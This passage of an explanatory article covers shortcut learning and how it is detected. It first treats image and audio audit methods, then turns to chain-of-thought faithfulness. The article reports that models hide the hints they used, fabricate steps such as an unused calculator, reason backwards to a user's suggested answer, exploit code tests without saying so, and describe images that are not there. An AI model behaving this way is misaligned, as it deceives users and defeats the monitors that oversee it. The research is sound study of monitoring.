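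- **Linearity.** If the model merely adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Both properties sound desirable, but a small example shows the trouble. Suppose that an X-ray has a watermark of brightness 0.5 and that the baseline brightness is 0. Model A ignores the watermark. Model B adds an amount to its output that depends on the brightness:

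| Brightness | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added by model B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

By completeness and linearity, the watermark's score is the amount at brightness 0.5 minus the amount at brightness 0. This is zero for both models, even though model B's output rises by 0.4 as the brightness goes from 0.3 to 0.7. Changing model A's behaviour below 0.3 could give the watermark a large score, even though model A's output would still stay the same between 0.3 and 0.7.

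The theorem covers every rule that uses only the score to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as "responds to the watermark" and "ignores it". For any such rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity here is the chance of detecting a model that responds, and specificity is the chance of correctly identifying one that doesn't. Each is calculated for the model of its kind that is hardest to classify. No rule can guarantee a better trade-off between the two than guessing; a coin flip, for example, gives 0.5 for both.

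The result holds only if the feature can vary continuously around its present value, the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough. The usual methods correctly recover the behaviour of linear models, which lack this flexibility.

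The plain gradient lacks completeness, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the example, the gradient is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always distinguishes the two kinds of model if the changes of interest are small enough, though it can fail for larger changes.

This result describes the worst case, which real networks might avoid. To check, the team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with the networks' actual responses. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

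This is compatible with the maps that highlighted a planted tag, because these image tests used a different kind of feature. Each feature was a single pixel, which the researchers varied by up to 10% of its range, whereas a tag covers many pixels and is either present or absent. Integrated Gradients is better suited to tags than to small changes in single pixels. If features don't interact and the baseline is the same image without the tag, the scores of the tag's pixels add up to exactly the change in output that removing the tag would cause.

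Bilodeau's team recommend the more direct method of changing the feature many times and recording the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, about five evaluations give a 90% chance of detecting this for one feature, with no false alarms. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so checking a whole image this way is infeasible, and users have to choose a suspicious part first.

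### Looking for patterns across many examples

SpRAy looks for unsuspected cues by collecting heat maps that explain a model's outputs across a whole dataset and grouping similar maps into clusters, which a person then inspects. The maps typically come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and gives each neuron a share according to its contribution, until the whole score is spread over the pixels. In a simple illustration, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red and all other digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for classification by colour and one for classification by shape.

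*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, tests SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of its datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and some combinations of class and cue made up 1% of those images. SpRAy gave usable labels for the cue in five of nine dataset versions. The labels were nearly perfect when the cue was background brightness. When the cue was a watermark's opacity, SpRAy identified 30 pictures of unsmiling people as having the bold watermark, but only 20% of them did.

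Some clusters reflected patterns other than the planted cue. In microscope images of tissue, SpRAy separated a few images with a black bar across them, although the planted cue was the colour cast of each hospital's images. In portraits where the planted cue was gender, it grouped the pictures by background colour. These results aren't necessarily errors, because the networks may have used the accidental cues too, but SpRAy did not reveal the planted ones.

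Automatic clustering almost never worked. The researchers had to draw the clusters by hand and try many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have reached the same labels.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, describe the patterns in words instead. Their system, from September 2026, works in four steps:

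1. It divides each recording into pieces of 100 milliseconds, silences different combinations of pieces, and estimates which ones matter most to the classifier.
2. It keeps the most important 10% of the recording, and six audio-language models describe what they hear.
3. For each of these models, a language model reduces the descriptions of 30 recordings per class to five recurring concepts.
4. It keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models produced an equivalent one.

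The researchers selected real recordings in which the target sound occurred together with another sound, such as applause with laughter, instead of inserting artificial sounds. To see whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they tested it on target recordings with and without the accompanying sound. The table gives the classifier's recall, averaged over target and non-target recordings.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Relevant concept found |
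|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | none |

The drop was statistically significant in four cases, and the system clearly named the cue in three of them. In the fourth, it gave "Continuous Sound", which is too vague to identify wind, although an engineer could listen to the selected pieces. The dog classifier hadn't learned to use the clock, and no concept about a clock appeared. The system also didn't name the planted cue for any of the five classifiers trained on recordings without it.

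Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but this covers only six classifiers. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none. The scoring was also generous, because a classifier without a shortcut passed as long as its list included the target sound. The list for the clean applause classifier also contained "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". The researchers attribute the first two to other sounds in the recordings and the third to misheard applause, but an engineer who didn't know whether a shortcut had been planted would have had to investigate all three.

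Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start from an attribute that somebody already suspects is a shortcut, whereas some other recent methods try to find unknown cues. The team compares the audited model's attribution maps with those of two other models, one trained to predict that attribute and one trained on more balanced data. They keep the results for each image separate, since an average over the dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images.

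### Removing a shortcut after finding it

The reproducibility study also compares five ways of correcting a model:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small balanced set.
- Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst.
- P-ClArC removes the cue's direction from the model's internal activity.
- RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters images until the model changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed, and adds the images where it hasn't to the training data.

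The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. All methods except CFKD had the true cue labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Hair colour, gender (asymmetric) | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
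| Tissue, hospital colour cast (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine dataset versions, but it had an important advantage. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on balanced data. DFR had to retrain a model on images it had mostly memorised already. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped to develop CFKD.

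The small validation sets made it hard to choose the best version of each corrected model. In most datasets, the rare groups had two validation images each, so a model's accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model could score well by luck, and for several methods the validation score was much higher than the model's accuracy on new images.

### Auditing the data before training

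Developers can look for likely shortcuts in a dataset before training a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built G-AUDIT to do this. It ranks a dataset's recorded attributes, such as age, clinic or year of collection, by two measures (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025).

An attribute's utility is how much it reveals about the answer. For an attribute A and answer Y, it is the mutual information

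MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H measures uncertainty in bits and the researchers also correct for chance. In the earlier example with the two scanners, half of the patients are sick, so the uncertainty about a patient is 1 bit. Knowing the scanner reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the scanner's utility is 0.53 before the correction.

Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input itself. This matters because a diagnostic model usually receives the image but not the record of where it came from. G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute, tests it on held-out examples, and measures the mutual information between its predictions and the true values.

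Disease can distort this measure. In the scanner example with 1,000 images, 82% of the patients with a visible lesion had a portable scan, so a model could predict the scanner fairly well from the lesion alone. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate predictors for sick and healthy patients when the disease affects the image.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a collection of 25,331 skin images that developers use to train models to recognise cancer.

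| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, image height and image width ranked highest on both measures, probably because they indicate the camera or clinic. Height and width remained detectable even after the researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had almost no utility, so a model would have gained little from using it as a shortcut in this dataset.

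To estimate how much harm a given utility could cause, the team trained models with an artificial, perfectly detectable cue, then reversed the cue's link to the answer. When the cue's utility matched that of the top-ranked skin attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop is roughly a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their links to the answer seldom reverse completely.

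The team also audited medical notes and intensive-care records. In two of three tasks on stigmatising language in the notes, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In the intensive-care data, many of the most detectable attributes were indicators that a measurement was missing.

A high ranking can be harmless, because some attributes are medically relevant and a good model should use them. A doctor or other expert has to decide which attributes are relevant. G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes, so it would miss a hospital tag that nobody had noted in the data.

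A given model might not use an attribute that is irrelevant to the disease, even if that attribute ranks highest on both utility and detectability. These measures describe the dataset, but the method a model learns also depends on its architecture, the random seed and the other cues available. In Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits and vehicles, for example, the vehicle would have ranked high on both measures, but the networks relied only on the digit.

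## Whether a model's own account matches what it computed

With language models, developers can more directly ask the model how it reached its answer. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is usually easy to follow, and developers monitor it for signs of shortcuts and reward hacking. The chain of thought helps them only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model that has learned from human writing can produce a convincing derivation of an answer it reached in some other way.

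### The hint test

As with heat maps, researchers can test a chain of thought by planting a cue. They

1. ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer;
2. ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer;
3. keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer;
4. check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their cues included an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations.

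*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

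*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes these results and repeats the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with public parameters. The models answered 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Every hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

| Hint | What the prompt added | Acknowledged |
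|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model chose this answer in a previous conversation | 36% |
| Expert | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| Metadata | Tags with the question give this answer as the key | 70% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Stolen key | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position A and added no text, so Young left it out of these rates.

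In some of the silent cases, the hint may have had no effect, because a model that sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another can switch by chance. With the sixth hint, models switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If chance caused that many switches under every hint, leaving them out would raise the rate for the "earlier answer" hint from 36% to about 50%, and the rate for the stolen key from 79% to 84%. The gap between the two would narrow from 43 percentage points to about 34.

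The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. A chain of thought might include the professor's opinion, a promise to work the problem out independently, and then a faulty derivation of the professor's answer. This mentions the hint without disclosing that it influenced the answer. Young's other scoring method counted any chain with a telltale keyword, such as "professor", as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The resulting rate for the expert hint was 97%, compared with 54% from the stricter judge. The table shows both scores for six of the models, along with how often a keyword appeared in the final answer, which follows the reasoning.

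| Model | Strict judge | Keywords, then panel | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% | 80% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% | 30% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than relying on a single rate for a model. In Young's study, the number of parameters a model uses explained only about 7% of the variation between models. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56% and 81%.

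Young interprets the low rates in the last column as suppression. A simpler explanation is that a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, a user who sees only GPT-OSS-120B's final answer would not learn about the hint.

Models may also acknowledge hints unusually often when the hints point to wrong answers. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The newest models in Young's study came out between late 2025 and early 2026, so its rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

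### Adding 36 and 59

The hint test can show that an explanation left something out, but not how the model computed its answer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic could compare a model's explanation with its computation for one small sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

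In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a model computed 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other found the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough estimate and the exact last digit are enough to determine the sum without carrying.

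The same paths appeared when the model answered the sum alone and when it answered in the conversation where it later explained itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model's explanation differed from its method because it may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written. It had to learn to do the sums without such guidance, and training produced a method that doesn't appear in those explanations.

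The tracing method comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. It has five steps:

1. Train a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it had 30 million features.
2. For one prompt, put the features in place of the neurons, add a correction for whatever they fail to reproduce, and hold the model's attention weights fixed.
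3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
4. Discard the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, and group the rest by meaning.
5. Change a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

The last step provides the strongest evidence. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model fills in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year is 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey's team replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

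The method also has serious limits. In a smaller test model, the features without corrections predicted the same next word as the original model only 50% of the time on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. The corrections close this gap, but nobody can interpret them. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of the prompt rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they get satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are among the successes. The evidence that the two paths exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing else contributed. The corrections could in principle contain an undetected step that carries the 1.

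In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark study three other models with a different method. They find that these models represent numbers on a helix, and propose that they add using a version of the Clock, the angle method from research on modular addition. Neither this account nor the previous one includes carrying a 1. The two accounts may differ because the models do, or because each research method reveals only part of a similar computation.

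Lindsey's team also traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation as it wrote chains of thought. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as its text indicated. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. When it had to multiply this cosine by 5 and the user suggested that the result was 4, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the model changed its written steps to reach the new one. On the square-root problem, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

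### When a model needs its written steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, and it gave its explanation after the answer. On harder problems, a model may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. The text is then part of the computation, and a monitor can read it. Emmons and colleagues make this case in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and find that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

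A later study compared easy and hard questions directly. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settled on an answer, using three methods at many points in the chain of thought:

- A probe, a small classifier that they had trained on the model's internal activity, predicted the final answer.
- They cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
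- Another language model read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, if any.

On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, but the language model reading the text reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the text reads as deliberation even though the model's answer is already settled. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved together.

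The team compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed over the chain of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.01 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.44 and 0.23. The claim that hard questions produce genuine reasoning therefore fits DeepSeek-R1 much better than GPT-OSS-120B.

A model may still be checking its answer after the answer has settled, so the later text can serve a purpose. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also changed considerably, although they didn't consistently coincide with that change. But much of the text wasn't needed for the answer. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the general-knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions,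 with similar accuracy.

How difficult a task is also depends on the model. Among DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its outputs, the probe could generally predict the answer earlier in larger models. It started near chance on the model with 1.5 billion parameters and was accurate almost immediately on the one with 671 billion. As models improve, they can probably do more tasks without written steps, so the protection that Emmons and colleagues describe would cover fewer tasks.

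### Steps that look important

Even if a model needs its chain of thought as a whole, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by restarting the model many times. From each point in a chain of thought, the model writes 50 new continuations, and V is the share that end in the original answer. The importance of a step is

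V after the step − V before it.

In one chain for a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally important, but the first didn't change V, while the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised V from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed V by more than 10 percentage points. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, worked through maths problems without its extended reasoning mode, only about 1.8% of its steps were consequential. The researchers then trained language models to find these steps from the text alone. When the original answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the limit of just over 60% set by measurement noise.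 When the original answer was right, the figure was only 8% to 16%, against a limit of 72%. The difference may be partly because Qwen3-1.7B invents some wrong answers in its last step, and these are easy to spot.

A step can score zero and still be logically necessary. If the model would write the same correct calculation in every continuation, V is already high before that calculation appears. The measure finds the points where the outcome changed, which are not always the steps a proof would need.

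The same method helps explain why hint tests find so much unfaithful reasoning. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 accounts of everyday moral conflicts in which most people had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When a hint suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained a consequential step. A hint makes a question easy because the model can answer without working anything out. The low rates of faithful reasoning in hint tests are therefore compatible with Emmons and colleagues' finding, which concerns tasks where the model depends on its written steps.

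### Through the written reasoning or around it

Hint tests detect only the influence of the hints that researchers think to add. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition that doesn't depend on a particular cue. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought, along the path P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes the direct path P → A. Their definition has three requirements:

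- **Sufficiency.** The chain of thought largely determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness.** Once the chain of thought is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity.** Changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

Suppose half of the prompts contain a hint, and the model answers D with the hint and B without it but writes the same reasoning both times. Someone who sees only the reasoning has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and seeing the prompt removes it. The mutual information between prompt and answer given the reasoning, I(P; A | C), is therefore 1 bit. If the reasoning mentions the hint whenever there is one, the reasoning alone determines the answer and I(P; A | C) falls to zero. The reasoning is then complete but may still be unnecessary,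 because a model that took its answer straight from the prompt would give the same answer if someone deleted the reasoning.

Jia and colleagues estimated sufficiency by having a separate model predict the answer from the chain of thought. They tried two ways to measure completeness and necessity. The first blocks the answer's access to either the prompt or the chain of thought and measures how far the answer's probabilities shift. The second takes the gradient of the loss on the answer and calculates the shares that fall on the words of the prompt and on the words of the chain of thought.

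To check these measures, they compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models acting as judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. The sufficiency and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but blocking access to the chain of thought gave the opposite ranking. Results from blocking access to the prompt became unreliable once a model was nearly certain of its answers. This is modest support for the gradient measures, because with only two models to rank, a useless measure would have had an even chance of getting the order right.

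The definition is also useful for training. In a method called CoT Gradient, the model writes its answers and earns its reward as usual, but only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to the parameter updates. Jia's team tested this on a code-repair task where a model could pass the visible tests by storing their answers in a table. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model often did this but almost never mentioned it in its reasoning. With CoT Gradient, it still exploited the tests, but its reasoning showed this much more often.

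In another experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems without hints, then tested saved copies of it by adding wrong hints. As ordinary training went on, the copies that followed a hint mentioned it less and less, even though the training had never rewarded them for hiding it. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning still mentioned the hinted value in about 90% of such cases. Both versions followed wrong hints about equally often and scored about the same without hints, so no one could have told from their accuracy that one had become harder to monitor.

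### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from internal activity

A model's internal activity can reveal the influence of a hint before the text does. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) in which probes predicted, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes predicted this as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought.

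In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026), Wang, He and colleagues follow the activity through a model's layers as it writes a chain of thought. They translate this activity into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, then train a classifier on how those words change to detect whether the chain is faithful to the model's computation. They score the classifier by averaging its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 0.5. Over five sets of examples, it averaged 0.75 for Qwen3 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1, while a language model that read only the text averaged about 0.58 for Qwen3. The classifier still misjudges about a quarter of the chains, and it can learn only from chains already labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

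Xiros and colleagues looked for a related mismatch in seven models, using maths problems they knew to be solvable or impossible. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the response would treat it as solvable. The probes relied on different directions in the models' activity. Warning in the prompt that a problem might be impossible changed only the prediction about the response in 19% to 55% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. It changed only the prediction about the problem in 7% to 18% of cases.

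The researchers conclude that the warnings mostly change what a model writes, and that its activity can indicate that a problem is impossible while the text presents an invented solution. But they trained the solvability probe on the correct labels, so it may have picked up features of impossible problems that the model represents but doesn't use, just as an image model can represent a hospital tag without relying on it.

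## Audits of image models by removing or controlling inputs

Two checks are simpler than a probe and need only a model's inputs and outputs, not access to its internal activity. An auditor can remove the part of the input that the intended method requires, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray. If the model still scores well, the rest of the image must contain information about the answer.

The auditor can also hold a suspected cue fixed. In the earlier example with 100 chest X-rays, this would mean testing only on images from the portable scanner. AUROC is more informative than accuracy for this check. The scanner rule would label all 50 of these patients sick and still be 90% accurate, because 45 of them are sick. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because it gives everyone the same output and can't rank a sick patient above a healthy one. The lesion rule would keep an AUROC of about 0.9.

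### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, masked parts of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They made five versions of the dataset:

- the full images
- images with the lungs blanked out along their exact outline
- images with a whole rectangle around the lungs blanked out
- images showing only the lungs, cut out along the outline
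- images showing only the rectangle

The rectangles hide the shape of the lung, which a lung-shaped hole still reveals. The team trained the same standard network on each version to recognise five conditions, then tested every model on every version.

Even with the rectangle missing in both training and testing, the models reached an AUROC of at least 0.74, with the lowest score for pneumonia, an infection of the lung itself. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the network predicted it better from the edges of the picture than this model did from those three facts.

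A network given only the edges of an X-ray has to use them, but one trained on full images might still rely on the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested the full-image models on masked images. For all five conditions, these models did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. On the lungs alone, their performance for some conditions was close to chance or below it. The comparison is a little uneven because two lungs on a black background look less like an ordinary X-ray than an image with only the lungs removed, so a model may fail on the lung-only images simply because they are unfamiliar.

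Some conditions also show outside the lungs. An enlarged heart stays visible when only the lungs are masked, and fluid can collect in the space around the lungs. To find out how much evidence remained, the researchers asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 images. The images with masked lungs included 35 cases of one of the conditions, and he found two, one of them an enlarged heart. He also had difficulty with complete images, partly because nobody had told him the direction of the beam, but two out of 35 is low enough to suggest that the networks were using something doctors don't.

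Whatever the models were using didn't carry over to other hospitals. On X-rays from ChestX-ray14, an American collection, the models trained without the rectangle scored between 0.52 and 0.58. The full-image models also dropped, to between 0.56 and 0.72.

### Eye photographs that seemed to pass

The same team repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, training networks to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma by comparing the size of the hollow in the middle of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the whole disc. The table gives the AUROC of models trained and tested on the same version of the images.

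| Visible part | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

Here the models do well with the disc and fail without it, as they should if they use the intended method. Sourget and colleagues then changed the size of the masks for only one class of images. With the smallest enlargement they tried, the AUROC of the model trained only on discs rose to 1.0. The model's output therefore depends heavily on the size of the visible area. Without the enlargement, this area is exactly the size of the disc, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

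The removal test could not have detected this cue, because disc size is part of the region that the test treats as legitimate. An attribution map centred on the disc would not reveal it either. The evidence is weaker for the model trained on full photographs, where no mask edge shows the disc's size. If that model also uses disc size, it could do worse for some groups of patients, because typical disc size differs between populations.

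### Questions about missing images

Chatbots that accept pictures also accept questions without them, so the removal test is easy to run. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them with no picture attached. On average, versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude described the missing picture without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. For most models, telling them to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100%. When the researchers asked which tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with details that fit its answer.

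They call such an answer a mirage. The rates come from the models' API. In the chat applications, the models more often pointed out that there was no picture, unless the message falsely mentioned an attachment.

A mirage may still contain the right answer. To measure how often, the team ran four models on six well-known benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

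The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

These percentages need a correction that the formula leaves out. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so coin flips would get half of them right. A model that scored 75% with the images and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 67%, although it had found no clue in the text. The raw accuracies are therefore more informative. Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to work them out for three models on three benchmarks. (The last column belongs to a remedy described below.)

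| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
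| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

Random guessing would give about 20% on the first two benchmarks and 25% on the third, so all three models used clues in the text. But the figures don't support the paper's statement that every model gained less from the images than it scored without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on the microscopy questions without images and gained 36.7 points from them, and on MedXpertQA-MM the images also added slightly more than the text alone had given. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

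### A text-only model at the top of an X-ray benchmark

ReXVQA is a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi's team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed every large multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

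Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data probably didn't include the questions. It must have learned regularities in how the benchmark's makers phrase questions and choose wrong options. The radiologists had no practice with these patterns, so the comparison favors the model. The result is strong evidence that the benchmark doesn't require X-rays, but the larger models on the list may have reached their scores in another way.

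### Telling a model to guess

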